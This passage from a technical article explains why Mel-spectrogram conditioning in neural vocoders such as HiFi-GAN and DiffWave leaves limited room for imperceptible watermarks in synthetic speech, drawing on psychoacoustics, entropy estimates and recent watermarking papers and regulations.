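# Watermarking synthetic speech inside neural vocoders: why Mel-spectrogram conditioning leaves little room for imperceptible marks

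## How a neural vocoder makes speech and what a watermark must do

A neural vocoder is a neural network that produces a speech waveform from a Mel-spectrogram, a grid of sound energies with one value per frequency band and time frame. Many text-to-speech systems use one as their last step. An audio watermark is a pattern in a recording that software can find and listeners should not notice. Several research groups have built vocoders, or altered their inputs, so that the synthetic speech contains a watermark and people can later trace its source. But the Mel-spectrogram determines much of how the speech must sound, so a watermark has to use details the spectrogram leaves undetermined, or changes too small to hear.

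### From a sentence to a waveform

*Natural TTS Synthesis by Conditioning WaveNet on Mel Spectrogram Predictions* (Shen, Pang and colleagues, 2017) describes Tacotron 2, a Google system that uses two networks to turn text such as "The train leaves at noon" into speech. The first network converts each character into a list of 512 numbers and runs these through layers that combine every character with its neighbours. It then produces the Mel-spectrogram one frame at a time, with a frame for every 12.5 milliseconds of speech. For each new frame, the network takes the previous frame as input, and an attention mechanism weights the characters so that the frames advance from "The" to "noon". A separate output estimates the probability that the sentence is over, and generation stops once that passes one half. The example sentence lasts about two seconds, so its spectrogram has about 160 frames of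 80 values each.

The second network, the vocoder, turns this grid into the waveform a loudspeaker needs, which in Tacotron 2 has 24,000 samples per second. Engineers call the Mel-spectrogram the vocoder's conditioning, meaning an input that the output must match.

Shen and colleagues tested how much the vocoder matters by asking listeners to rate speech from 1 to 5 and averaging the ratings into a mean opinion score (MOS). They first had the first network predict ordinary spectrograms, without the Mel step, and converted these to sound with Griffin-Lim, an older algorithm that estimates the information a spectrogram lacks. This speech scored 3.94. Replacing Griffin-Lim with WaveNet, a neural vocoder that generates one sample after another, raised the score to 4.51. With Mel-spectrograms, which are far more compact, WaveNet scored 4.53, compared with 4.58 for professional recordings.

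Since software can compute a Mel-spectrogram from any recording, engineers can train the two networks separately and exchange one vocoder for another. The exchange slightly lowers speech quality because predicted Mel-spectrograms are smoother than real ones. When Shen and colleagues gave predicted Mel-spectrograms to a WaveNet trained only on real ones, its score dropped from 4.52 to 4.36. Published vocoder scores often come from Mel-spectrograms of real recordings, which are the easier case.

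Some newer systems, such as the VALL-E family, generate the tokens of a neural audio codec (a compression network) and need no Mel-spectrogram. Other recent systems still use one. *GAMW* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) cites CosyVoice2 and GLM-TTS, which first generate speech tokens, then turn them into a Mel-spectrogram, which a vocoder converts to audio.

### How to compute a Mel-spectrogram

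The calculation has four steps, which Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MelShield*, set out in formulas. It starts with the short-time Fourier transform. This cuts the waveform $y$ into short overlapping frames and measures how much of each frequency every frame contains:

$$Y(t,k)=\sum_{s=0}^{N-1} w_s\,y_{tH+s}\,\exp\Big(-\frac{2\pi i\,ks}{N}\Big)$$

Here $t$ numbers the frames, $k$ the frequencies and $s$ the samples within a frame. The imaginary unit is $i$, $N$ is the number of samples in a frame, and $H$ is the hop, the number of samples from the start of one frame to the start of the next. The window $w$ fades each frame in and out. Both vocoders described below use frames of 1,024 samples and a hop of 256. At 22,050 samples per second, each frame lasts about 46 milliseconds and a new one starts about every 12 milliseconds.

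Each $Y(t,k)$ is a complex number. It holds the strength of a frequency and also its phase, that is, the point the wave has reached in its cycle. The second step takes the magnitude $|Y(t,k)|$, or its square, and so drops the phase. The third adds up neighbouring frequencies into bands with a set of overlapping triangular filters $b_c$, and the fourth takes the logarithm:

$$\tilde{X}(t,c)=\log\Big(\sum_k b_c(k)\,|Y(t,k)|^{p}+\epsilon\Big)$$

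The index $c$ runs over the bands, usually 80 of them. The exponent $p$ is 1 for magnitudes and 2 for energies, though people call both "energy". The small constant $\epsilon$ keeps the logarithm's argument above zero.

The filters follow the Mel scale, which is based on experiments where listeners judged distances between pitches. A common version converts a frequency $f$ in hertz into $2595\log_{10}(1+f/700)$ mels. The first thousand mels cover 0 to 1,000 hertz, the second thousand reach about 3,430 hertz and the third about 9,330. Bands of equal width in mels are therefore narrow in hertz at low frequencies and wide at high ones. Shen and colleagues say this suits speech because low frequencies matter most for understanding words, while noisy consonants such as "s" dominate the high ones, where fine detail matters less.

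The logarithm compresses the range between loud and quiet. It also makes a small edit to the grid a proportional change in magnitude. With natural logarithms and $p=1$, adding 0.1 to an entry raises the magnitude in that band by about a tenth, whether the band was loud or quiet.

### Two kinds of vocoder: HiFi-GAN and DiffWave

WaveNet sounds good but is slow, because it must compute each sample before it can start the next. *HiFi-GAN* (Kong, Kim and Bae, 2020) reports that a WaveNet ran at 0.003 times real time on a V100 graphics card. The HiFi-GAN vocoder produced speech 168 times faster than real time on the same card, because it computes the whole waveform in a single forward pass.

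HiFi-GAN's generator takes the Mel-spectrogram and stretches it in stages until each frame becomes 256 samples. After every stage, several groups of filters process spans of different lengths in parallel, and the generator adds their outputs. This helps with speech, where fast vibrations and slow changes overlap.

The generator is trained against discriminators, which are networks that learn to tell real recordings from generated speech. The discriminators are trained to output 1 for a recording and 0 for generated speech, while the generator is trained to bring their output for its speech closer to 1. One group of discriminators takes every second, third, fifth, seventh or eleventh sample, which exposes errors in periodic sounds such as vowels. Another group takes the waveform at full resolution and in two smoothed versions. Two further training losses, one of which compares Mel-spectrograms,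 keep the output close to the recording. In a listening test with 50 sentences, the largest version of the generator scored 4.36 and the recordings scored 4.45.

HiFi-GAN's generator has no random input, so after training, the same Mel-spectrogram always gives the same waveform. For watermarking, this design choice matters more than the model's speed.

DiffWave, by contrast, begins with noise. Kong, Ping and colleagues (2020), in *DiffWave*, trained a network on recordings mixed with varying amounts of random noise, and its task was to predict the noise. To generate speech, the vocoder draws a waveform of pure noise, $x_T$, and cleans it step by step:

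$$x_{t-1}=\frac{x_t-c_t\,\hat{n}_t}{\sqrt{1-\beta_t}}+\sigma_t z,\qquad c_t=\beta_t\,(1-A_t)^{-1/2}$$

Each pass subtracts part of the network's noise estimate $\hat{n}_t$, scaled by $c_t$, and adds back a little fresh noise $z$, scaled by $\sigma_t$, until speech remains after the last pass. The estimate depends on the current waveform, the step number and the Mel-spectrogram, which enters every layer of the network. The fixed numbers $\beta_t$ set how much noise belongs to each step, and $A_t$ is the product of the values $1-\beta$ for all steps up to $t$.

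DiffWave's full procedure takes 20 to 200 steps, depending on the version, and a shortened one takes six. With 200 steps, it scored 4.44, compared with 4.52 for the recordings. A different group of listeners rated HiFi-GAN, so these scores can't be used to rank the two vocoders. Even with six steps, the smaller DiffWave model ran only 5.6 times faster than real time on a V100 card.

DiffWave starts each run from different noise, so two runs on the same Mel-spectrogram produce different waveforms. This variation is the vocoder's sampling freedom, which HiFi-GAN lacks. A random start does not require many generation steps. *WaveFM* (Luo, Miao and Duan, 2025) describes a related vocoder that can generate a waveform in one step from a random starting point shaped partly by the Mel-spectrogram.

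### Four demands on a watermark

A watermarking system has an embedder, which puts a message of $L$ bits, the payload, into the speech, and an extractor, which tries to recover the bits from whatever recording it is later given. A zero-bit mark carries no message, so the extractor only detects whether the mark is present. For longer payloads, the usual measure is bit accuracy, the share of bits recovered correctly, with 0.5 expected from guessing.

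The mark must be inaudible: the speech should sound like the host signal, the same speech without the mark. It must also be recoverable after people compress the file, add noise or change the sampling rate. Jin and colleagues combine these two demands in one condition. If $x$ is the host signal, $x_w$ the marked speech and $\mathcal{T}$ some later processing, then

$$q(x,\mathcal{T}(x_w))\ge\tau_q \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{BitAcc}(m,\mathcal{D}(\mathcal{T}(x_w)))\ge\tau_{\mathrm{acc}}$$

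where $q$ is a quality score, $m$ the payload, $\mathcal{D}$ the extractor, and the two $\tau$ values are thresholds that depend on the use. Quality appears here because an attacker who ruins the speech along with the mark has gained little.

The payload must be large enough for its purpose. Sixteen bits are enough to identify 65,536 sources. A service with a hundred million accounts needs at least 27 bits to give each one its own number, plus any bits for error correction.

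Finally, nobody else should be able to forge the mark and falsely attribute a recording to an innocent source. One protection is to require a secret key for both embedding and extraction. With the wrong key, the extractor's output should be indistinguishable from its output for unmarked speech.

A made-up example shows how these demands conflict. Suppose a clip has 990 places where a small change would go unheard, and the extractor misreads four in ten of them after compression. With a 10-bit payload, the provider can repeat each bit in 99 places, and a majority vote recovers it correctly about 98% of the time. With 90 bits, each gets only 11 places, and the vote is right about 75% of the time. Larger changes would survive compression better, but listeners would notice them. The provider could also accept some wrong bits, but this would make forgery easier. A forger who guesses 10 bits at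 random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting them all right. If the checker accepts up to two wrong bits, the chance rises to 56 in 1,024, or about 1 in 18.

Real systems spread bits more cleverly than this, and they can carry a longer payload with only a modest loss of accuracy and audio quality. When Zhang and colleagues raised their watermark's payload from 16 to 100 bits on CosyVoice2, bit accuracy on untouched speech fell from 100% to 99.8%. PESQ, a computed score of up to about 4.6 for closeness to a reference recording, fell from 4.30 to 4.06.

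### Where the mark enters and whom it identifies

In post-hoc watermarking, a separate program adds the mark to a finished waveform. WavMark and AudioSeal, two widely used research systems, work this way. The method works on any audio, including recordings of real people, and does not require access to the synthesiser. Jin and colleagues object that an operator can bypass or disable a separate program. This objection is strongest when a company publishes its model for others to run, because removing the mark may then only require deleting a line of code.

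In-generation watermarking embeds the mark during synthesis. Designers have put the mark in the Mel-spectrogram before it reaches the vocoder, in the vocoder's weights, in small modules attached to the vocoder, and in the starting noise of a diffusion vocoder such as DiffWave. Embedding the mark this way does not automatically make it harder to switch off. MelShield, by Jin and colleagues, alters the Mel-spectrogram and leaves the vocoder unchanged, so an operator who controls the software could still skip that step. The mark is harder to switch off when the vocoder's weights produce marked speech on their own, provided the operator has no unmarked copy of the vocoder.

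Many papers avoid this problem by assuming a weaker attacker. *VocBulwark* (Liu, Li and Yin, 2026) assumes one who has only the published audio, without the model, its weights or any knowledge of the watermarking method. This attacker can add noise or echo, cut or stretch the clip, pass it through a codec, or combine these. The assumption fits a company that runs its synthesiser on its own servers better than it fits an openly published model.

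Liu and colleagues also argue that post-hoc marks can track content but cannot establish which model made it. Any payload can hold a model's number, so the claim is too strong if it means otherwise. A better argument is that nothing ties a post-hoc mark to a particular model, since anyone who has the embedder, and the key if there is one, can put the same number on other audio.

A watermark's payload, the number it carries, can identify a model or a user. In VocBulwark, the provider gives each copy of the model an identifier, such as a licence number, and all speech from that copy should carry it. This kind of payload can stay the same for years, so a vocoder could learn it as a fixed pattern during training. A payload that identifies a user has to change from one account to the next, so the system must accept a new payload each time it makes speech.

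MelShield gives each user a message and a key. Checking a suspicious clip requires the original Mel-spectrogram from its synthesis, so a large service must store one for every clip and find the right one later. Zhang and colleagues' extractor needs only the suspicious audio.

### Fraud and the law

Demand for such marks comes from voice-cloning fraud and, more recently, from legislation. A short sample of a voice is now enough to imitate it. Good figures on the damage are scarce. *WaveVerify* (Pujari and Rattani, 2025) repeats reports that deepfake fraud attempts rose by more than 1,300% in 2024, but that figure is second-hand and not specific to voices. China's mandatory standard GB 45438-2025, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity technology—Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025), took effect on 1 September 2025. It covers explicit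 labels, which people can perceive, and implicit labels in the file's data. For audio files, a guide listed in Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Guidelines on Identification Methods for AI-Generated Synthetic Audio Content* covers implicit labels in metadata, which is separate from the waveform. In the European Union, Article 50(2) of the AI Act obliges providers to make synthetic audio detectable through machine-readable marks. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the duty began on 2 August 2026, and breaches of the transparency rules can bring fines of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), so the duty now applies to all systems. A voluntary code of practice from June 2026 generally calls for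 signatories to use several layers of marking, including signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark, according to Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content*. The law firm PLMJ notes that the code recommends building the watermark into the model. The European duty is to reveal that speech is artificial, which a zero-bit mark can do. Tracing a fraudulent clip to the customer who ordered it requires a payload containing that customer's number, or records that identify the customer.

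## What a Mel-spectrogram fixes and what it leaves free

A Mel-spectrogram contains far fewer numbers than the waveform a vocoder makes from it. With the settings Kong and colleagues chose for HiFi-GAN, one second of speech has 22,050 samples but about 86 frames of 80 Mel values each. That is about 6,900 values, or roughly one for every three samples.

Each Mel value puts one condition on the waveform. Since 6,900 conditions cannot determine 22,050 samples, each second of speech can change slightly in at least 15,000 independent ways without changing its Mel-spectrogram. But most of these changes would make the speech noisy or unnatural, so the count is a poor measure of the room for a watermark.

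### Phase and detail within bands

The Mel calculation drops the phase of every frequency and then merges the 513 magnitudes in each frame into 80 bands. Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Neural Vocoder from Range-Null Space Decomposition*, treat the merging as a matrix product. Let $a$ be the list of 513 magnitudes in one frame and $B$ the 80-by-513 matrix of filter weights. The Mel values before the logarithm are then $v=Ba$, and the magnitudes split into two components:

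$$a=B^{+}B\,a+(I-B^{+}B)\,a$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix and $B^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse of $B$, the nearest thing to an inverse that a non-square matrix has. The range component, $B^{+}Ba$, equals $B^{+}v$, so software can compute it directly from the Mel values. The null component, $(I-B^{+}B)a$, has no effect on the Mel values, because multiplying it by $B$ gives zero. Li and colleagues built a vocoder that computes the range component and uses a neural network to estimate the null component and the phase.

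The null component has 433 dimensions per frame, within which the magnitudes can vary as long as none falls below zero. Of these, 141 cover the frequencies between 8,000 hertz, where the bands usually stop, and 11,025 hertz, the upper limit for speech at this sampling rate. The vocoder must generate that part of the sound from the rest. The other 292 dimensions describe how energy is spread within the bands.

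Waveforms with different shapes can have nearly the same Mel-spectrogram. Suppose a waveform is the sum of steady tones at 500 and 1,000 hertz, each with amplitude 1, whose peaks coincide. It rises to 2 and falls to about −1.1 in every cycle. Shifting the higher tone by a quarter of its own cycle produces a waveform that swings evenly between −1.76 and 1.76. Because the tones lie in different Mel bands, the values in those bands stay almost the same, and only the faint values between them change noticeably.

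Two neighbouring filters that peak at 7,000 and 7,280 hertz illustrate the loss within bands. Between the peaks, the lower filter's weight falls in a straight line from 1 to 0, while the upper filter's rises from 0 to 1. A tone of strength 2 at 7,140 hertz, halfway between the peaks, adds 1 to each band. Two tones of strength 1 at 7,080 and 7,200 hertz also add 1 to each band, because the lower filter gives them weights of 0.71 and 0.29 and the upper filter gives them the reverse. The Mel values are nearly identical, but the pair of tones beats 120 times per second, while the single tone is steady. A listener would probably hear the beating, so a change can be audible even if it barely changes the Mel-spectrogram.

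A vocoder can estimate much of the missing detail because it has learned what speech is like. Li and colleagues compared several vocoders on LJSpeech, a dataset with about 24 hours of one woman reading aloud. HiFi-GAN reached a PESQ of 3.57 against the original recordings. BigVGAN, which has eight times as many parameters, reached 4.11 from the same kind of input.

### How overlapping frames restrict the phase

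The phase is less free than the Mel calculation suggests, because the frames overlap. Each sample falls within four frames and affects the magnitudes in all of them. Before these magnitudes are merged into Mel bands, there are about 44,000 per second of speech, twice the number of samples. *Phase Retrieval* (2015) lists conditions under which such magnitudes determine most signals completely, except that a real waveform and its inverted copy have the same magnitudes. The frames must overlap, and the window must have no zeros and cover at most half of the signal. The usual speech settings roughly meet these conditions.

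The Griffin-Lim algorithm exploits this overlap. It starts from a random guess at the waveform and computes its spectrogram. It then keeps the phases, replaces the magnitudes with the known ones, converts the result back into a waveform and repeats. According to *STFT Phase Retrieval* (2015), the mismatch with the known magnitudes keeps shrinking, and the algorithm tends to find the right signal when frames overlap substantially, but it isn't guaranteed to. *Generative adversarial network-based approach to signal reconstruction from magnitude spectrograms* (2018) adds that the algorithm may never produce good audio from an artificially created spectrogram. Neighbouring frames share samples, so an arbitrary grid of magnitudes may not match any waveform.

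The merging leaves only 80 values per frame, and Griffin-Lim does much worse with them. In *MelGAN*, Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2019) asked listeners to rate speech that different methods had rebuilt from Mel-spectrograms. Griffin-Lim scored 1.57, WaveNet 4.05 and the original recordings 4.52. In the earlier test by Shen and colleagues, Griffin-Lim scored 3.94 with ordinary spectrograms. Different people rated the two sets, but a gap this large suggests that the merging removes much of what the algorithm needs.

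Even the full set of magnitudes barely constrains the relative phase of sounds that are well separated. *Stable Phase Retrieval in Infinite Dimensions* (2016) gives the example of two bursts of sound with a short silence between them. Shifting the phase of each burst separately makes no audible difference. *Stable Gabor phase retrieval for multivariate functions* (2019) proves, for one standard type of spectrogram, that reconstruction becomes unstable only when the energy lies in disconnected areas like these. Within a connected area, the magnitudes determine the phase reliably.

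*PhaseAug* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2022) tested phase changes on real speech. The method delays or advances each of the 513 frequencies by a slightly different time, which stays constant throughout the clip. Unrelated shifts at neighbouring frequencies caused noticeable distortion, so Lee and colleagues smoothed the shifts across frequencies. This left a typical variation of about three quarters of a sample, or 35 microseconds.

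After this treatment, the Mel values of recordings changed by only 0.024 on average, compared with an average error of 0.22 when HiFi-GAN rebuilt speech from its Mel-spectrogram. Listeners rated the treated recordings 4.03 and the originals 4.08, a difference within the margin of error. The waveform can therefore change in ways that don't show up in the Mel-spectrogram or an ordinary rating test, although listeners might have heard smaller differences in a direct comparison. The failed first attempt also shows that most combinations of phase shifts are unusable.

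The amount of freedom depends on the speech sound. Vowels are nearly periodic, and Morrison, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Chunked Autoregressive GAN for Conditional Waveform Synthesis*, write the phase of a periodic signal as a running total:

$$\phi_t=\phi_{t-1}+\frac{2\pi}{r}f_t$$

Here $f_t$ is the frequency at sample $t$ and $r$ is the sampling rate. The pitch and the starting phase determine the phase at every later sample, so a vocoder has little freedom when it generates a vowel. Noisy consonants such as "s" don't have this constraint. Morrison and colleagues cite earlier work on vocoders that generate one sample at a time. That work found much less uncertainty about the next sample in voiced sounds than in unvoiced ones.

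### How training narrows the choice

HiFi-GAN produces one waveform for each Mel-spectrogram, and its training determines which one. The generator $G$ learns by minimising a sum of three losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_G=\sum_{j=1}^{8}\big(\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv},j}+2\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{FM},j}\big)+45\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Mel}}$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv},j}=\mathbb{E}\big[(D_j(G(s))-1)^2\big]$$

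$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{FM},j}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i \tfrac{1}{N_i}\big\|D_j^i(x)-D_j^i(G(s))\big\|_1\Big]$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Mel}}=\mathbb{E}\big[\|\mathrm{Mel}(x)-\mathrm{Mel}(G(s))\|_1\big]$$

In these formulas, $x$ is a recording and $s$ is its Mel-spectrogram. $D_j$ is one of the eight discriminators, and $D_j^i$ is the set of $N_i$ values in its layer $i$. $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over the training data, and the double bars denote a sum of absolute differences. The weights of 1, 2 and 45 do not rank the losses by importance, because each loss has its own scale.

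The Mel loss penalises a watermark that alters the Mel values, but not one that changes only the phase or the distribution of energy within bands. HiFi-GAN's standard configuration computes this loss up to 11,025 hertz, although the input stops at 8,000, so training also constrains frequencies missing from the input.

The feature-matching loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{FM}}$, compares the discriminators' internal features for the recording and the output. Morrison and colleagues point out that the first layer is only one simple operation away from the waveform, so a different phase can cause a large loss even when the difference is inaudible. When they gave a generator the preceding waveform samples, from which it could infer the phase, this loss fell significantly. A phase watermark will therefore raise the loss where the generator could have predicted the recording's phase. In noisy sounds,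 where it could not, the loss is already high and a watermark may add little.

The adversarial loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}}$, compares the output with recordings in general. It penalises anything that helps the discriminators recognise generated speech, including a watermark if they learn to detect it. This directly conflicts with the purpose of a zero-bit mark, which is to let software recognise generated speech.

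A watermark is still possible despite this conflict. In *Collaborative Watermarking for Adversarial Speech Synthesis*, Juvela and Wang (2024) kept all of HiFi-GAN's losses and added one that rewarded the generator for making its speech easier for a separate detector to identify. They measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate when a detector is set to miss generated speech as often as it wrongly flags recordings. For one detector, the added loss reduced this rate from 3.5% to 1.6% without significantly changing listeners' ratings. The 3.5% rate without the added loss also shows that the usual training had left detectable traces in unmarked speech.

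The losses pull the output towards the recording, but forcing a closer match can make speech worse. When Kumar and colleagues added a loss that compared MelGAN's output with the recording sample by sample, MelGAN's rating fell from 3.09 to 2.59. The Mel-spectrogram does not contain the information needed for such a match.

The output need not follow the Mel-spectrogram exactly either. Kong and colleagues gave HiFi-GAN Mel-spectrograms predicted from text by Tacotron 2. The vocoder reproduced them accurately, and its speech scored 3.91. After the vocoder was trained further on predicted Mel-spectrograms, its output matched the input less closely but scored 4.18. It had probably learned to correct errors in the predictions, so the result does not show that every departure from the input is harmless.

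### Three places for a watermark

A designer can put a watermark in the Mel values, in the details those values don't determine, or in the random sampling that some vocoders already use.

Watermarking by changing the Mel values works with any vocoder that follows its input closely. In MelShield, Jin and colleagues add a faint pattern to these values, and the vocoder turns it into sound along with the speech. But the Mel values determine most of what listeners hear, so hearing thresholds limit the pattern's strength.

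A watermark in the details that the Mel-spectrogram leaves free barely changes the spectrogram, but it produces a waveform that the original vocoder would not have. The designer cannot control these details by editing the vocoder's input and has to modify the vocoder or process its output. Juvela and Wang's generator could place its watermark in these details, but the Mel loss used in training only discourages changes to the Mel values, so the watermark may alter both the Mel values and the free details.

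If the vocoder starts from random noise, the embedder can pick an output that carries the message. Groot, as Jin and colleagues describe it, puts the message into the starting noise of a diffusion model. The principle is easier to see in the vocoder from *WaveGlow* (2018), which draws one noise value for each audio sample and transforms the noise $z$ into speech through a chain of reversible steps:

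$$z\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I),\qquad x=f_0\circ f_1\circ\cdots\circ f_k(z)$$

The steps depend on the Mel-spectrogram. Anyone who has the model, the Mel-spectrogram and the exact waveform can run the steps backwards and recover the noise.

An embedder could encrypt the message so that its bits look random, then use each bit to set the sign of one noise value. Both signs are equally likely in unmarked noise, so the marked noise would have the same distribution. The marked speech would sound as good, on average, as any other speech from this vocoder. Its PESQ against a particular unmarked clip could still be low, but so could the PESQ between two unmarked clips generated from different noise. In principle, this scheme carries 22,050 bits per second, although rounding and compression would corrupt many of them.

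### Sampling freedom as entropy

Such a watermark can carry only as many bits as the vocoder's sampling freedom allows. Measured in bits, this freedom is the entropy of the waveform given the Mel-spectrogram:

$$H(X\mid S)=-\sum_s p(s)\sum_x p(x\mid s)\log_2 p(x\mid s)$$

Let $S$ be the Mel-spectrogram given to the vocoder and $X$ the waveform it produces, with each sample rounded to 16 bits so that the number of possible waveforms is finite. The conditional entropy $H(X\mid S)$ is the average uncertainty, in bits, about $X$ when $S$ is known. If marked speech has the same distribution as unmarked speech and the extractor always recovers a random $L$-bit message, then $L\le H(X\mid S)$, because the waveform cannot carry more information than its own uncertainty.

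HiFi-GAN always produces the same waveform from a given Mel-spectrogram. That waveform has probability 1, so HiFi-GAN's sampling freedom is $\log_2 1=0$. A vast number of other waveforms would fit the same Mel-spectrogram, but HiFi-GAN never produces them, so the embedder has nothing to choose from. Marking its speech requires changing the Mel values, the vocoder or the finished waveform.

Adding a noise input does not guarantee much sampling freedom. Kumar and colleagues fed noise to MelGAN's generator and noticed little audible difference in the speech. This surprised them because many waveforms fit each Mel-spectrogram, although earlier research on images had also found that noise matters little when the conditioning is strong. A listening test cannot show whether the generator ignored the noise, which would leave its sampling freedom near zero, or used it to change details that nobody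 could hear, which would suit a watermark very well.

*WaveFlow* (2019) offers a basis for estimating the entropy in vocoders that do use their noise. It compares models trained to assign high probability to real recordings, given an 80-band Mel-spectrogram with a hop of 256 samples. Such training forces a model to allow for all the variation in the recordings, whereas vocoders trained against discriminators tend to concentrate on a few likely outputs. The best model had an average log-likelihood of 5.161 on LJSpeech recordings it had not seen. If this is a natural logarithm per sample, for waveforms scaled to between −1 and 1, the uncertainty at 16-bit precision is

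$$15\ln 2-5.161\approx 5.24\ \text{nats}\approx 7.6\ \text{bits per sample}$$

or about 167,000 bits per second. This is a rough estimate of a vocoder's sampling freedom, valid only if its outputs vary about as much as the recordings do. It is just under half of the 352,800 bits that store a second of such audio, and thousands of times more than the 27 bits needed to number a hundred million accounts.

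Most of this freedom lies in tiny differences between samples. Removing one bit of precision lowers the estimate by about one bit per sample, so at 8-bit precision the average would be close to zero, though noisy consonants would keep some freedom. Compression or re-synthesis can also destroy these differences.

Operators may also give up some sampling freedom to improve the sound. *WaveFlow* gives 0.6 as the default standard deviation of WaveGlow's noise during synthesis, instead of the 1.0 used in the formula above. This reduces the entropy of the noise by $\log_2(1/0.6)\approx 0.74$ bits per sample, or about 16,000 bits per second.

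## Why the perceptual margin is narrow: the argument step by step

A diffusion vocoder may be able to produce an enormous number of waveforms from one Mel-spectrogram, but a watermark can use only differences that listeners don't notice. The perceptual margin is how much speech can change before they notice. Hearing researchers measure it in decibels (dB), a logarithmic unit. An increase of 20 dB multiplies a sound's amplitude by ten, and an increase of 1 dB raises it by about 12%.

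### How one sound hides another

The inner ear separates sound by frequency, much as a row of overlapping filters would. The handbook chapter *Psychoacoustics* gives the average width of these filters, in hertz, for young listeners with normal hearing:

$$W=24.7\,(0.00437F+1)$$

$F$ is the frequency at the centre of the filter. The filter is about 132 hertz wide at 1,000 hertz and 456 hertz wide at 4,000 hertz. When two sounds fall into the same filter, the stronger one can make the weaker one inaudible, an effect called masking.

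How much a sound can hide depends on whether it is a tone or a noise. Painter and Spanias, in *Perceptual Coding of Digital Audio*, compare two experiments. In one, a narrow band of noise at 80 dB hid a tone of up to 76 dB, or 63% of the noise's amplitude. In the other, a tone at 80 dB hid noise of only up to 56 dB, or about 6% of the tone's amplitude. A tone generally hides noise only when the noise is 21 to 28 dB weaker.

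From such figures, a program can estimate how strong a watermark may be at each frequency:

$$T(f)=\max\big(E(f)-\Delta,\;Q(f)\big)$$

Here $E(f)$ is the level of the speech in the filter centred on $f$. The gap $\Delta$ is about 4 dB for a tone under noise and about 24 dB for noise under a tone, and $Q(f)$ is the faintest sound listeners can hear in silence. A mark that stays below $T$ at every frequency should be inaudible. The value of $Q$ is uncertain because the designer doesn't know how loudly people will play the recording. It also varies between people, and according to *Psychoacoustics*, a person's threshold can lie 20 dB above or below the average and still count as normal.

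Masking also extends in time. Painter and Spanias say that a sound can mask others for 50 to 300 milliseconds after it ends, while *Psychoacoustics* gives 100 to 200 milliseconds as the time within which the effect disappears. Backward masking, in which a sound hides what came before it, reaches back only 1 or 2 milliseconds, and practised listeners often show little or none.

### The smallest changes listeners notice

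A watermark can add a new sound or change the level of sounds already present. According to LibreTexts' *Just Noticeable Difference*, most people notice a 0.5 dB change in a sound at 80 dB, but at 40 dB the change must be 1.5 dB.

Changes in one part of the spectrum are harder to notice. Caswell-Midwinter and Whitmer (2019), in *Discrimination of Gain Increments in Speech-Shaped Noises*, summarise two earlier experiments on listeners with normal hearing and add their own on people with hearing loss. In *Discrimination of Gain Increments in Speech* (2019), they repeated the test with recorded sentences. The table compares the thresholds from these studies with one for pure tones, from the control group in *Dissociation of Detection and Discrimination of Pure Tones following Bilateral Lesions*. The last column gives each threshold in the natural-logarithm units of a Mel-spectrogram.

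| Change | Listeners | Just noticeable | Mel-spectrogram units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of a pure tone | normal hearing | 1.6–1.7 dB | 0.18–0.20 |
| Peak in noise, at 1,000 hertz | 3, trained, normal hearing | 2.1 dB | 0.24 |
| Peak in noise, at 8,000 hertz | 3, trained, normal hearing | 2.5 dB | 0.29 |
| Second formant (vocal-tract resonance) of a vowel | 5, normal hearing | 4 dB | 0.46 |
| One band of steady, speech-like noise | 38, mostly with hearing loss | 2.8 dB | 0.32 |
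| One octave of recorded sentences | 41, with hearing loss | 6.3–9.6 dB | 0.73–1.11 |

Listeners needed a much larger change to notice it in sentences than in steady noise, probably because the level of speech varies constantly. People with normal hearing might do better on sentences than the last row suggests. But everyone in these tests compared two sounds directly, which someone who receives a single clip can't do.

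The thresholds apply to changes that last for the whole sound, but a watermark usually raises some Mel values and lowers others in a pattern that differs from frame to frame. Randomly raising and lowering a tone's amplitude by a fraction $m$ has the same effect as adding noise with $m$ times the tone's amplitude. To keep that noise 24 dB weaker than the tone, $m$ can be at most 0.063, or about half a decibel. By this rough estimate, a rapidly changing pattern in a vowel has about an eighth of the 4 dB available to a steady change. A slower pattern could be stronger, but it would carry fewer bits.

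### Phase in voiced speech

Liu and colleagues give speech's "inherent sensitivity to phase and temporal perturbations" as a reason why the watermarking modules that work in image generators are hard to adapt to vocoders. Whether listeners hear a phase change depends on which frequencies it affects.

A voice with a pitch of 200 hertz has component tones, called harmonics, at 200, 400, 600 hertz and so on. *Psychoacoustics* reports that listeners can pick out a single harmonic only if its neighbours are at least 1.25 auditory filter widths away. When harmonics are 200 hertz apart, listeners can do this up to about 1,250 hertz. Above that, several harmonics fall within the same filter, and their relative phases affect its output.

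Suppose three equally strong harmonics share a filter and their peaks coincide once per pitch period. Their combined amplitude swings between 0 and 3 times that of a single harmonic. Shifting the middle harmonic by a quarter of its cycle narrows the range to 1 to 2.24. The energy is the same and the Mel values hardly change, but the pulses in amplitude are weaker, and a listener may hear a less buzzy voice. Delaying all three harmonics by the same time would leave the pulses unchanged, which may explain why Lee and colleagues had to smooth their phase shifts across frequencies to avoid distortion.

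Liu and colleagues' remark is therefore right about relative phase within a filter, but it does not hold for every change of phase. A watermark could use small delays that neighbouring harmonics share.

### The four premises

The claim that a Mel-spectrogram leaves little room for an imperceptible watermark rests on four premises:

1. Mel values describe what the ear uses, so listeners tend to hear changes to them.
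2. Training penalises a vocoder whose output departs from the Mel-spectrogram.
3. The details that the Mel-spectrogram leaves free are either audible or easily lost.
4. Vocoded speech already has flaws, and a watermark adds to them.

Papers on watermarking support parts of this argument, but none of those discussed here proves the whole.

### Whether listeners hear changes to Mel values

The Mel-spectrogram follows the ear's frequency resolution closely. Around 1,000 and 4,000 hertz, roughly three of its 80 bands fit into one auditory filter, so it captures most spectral changes that a listener could hear.

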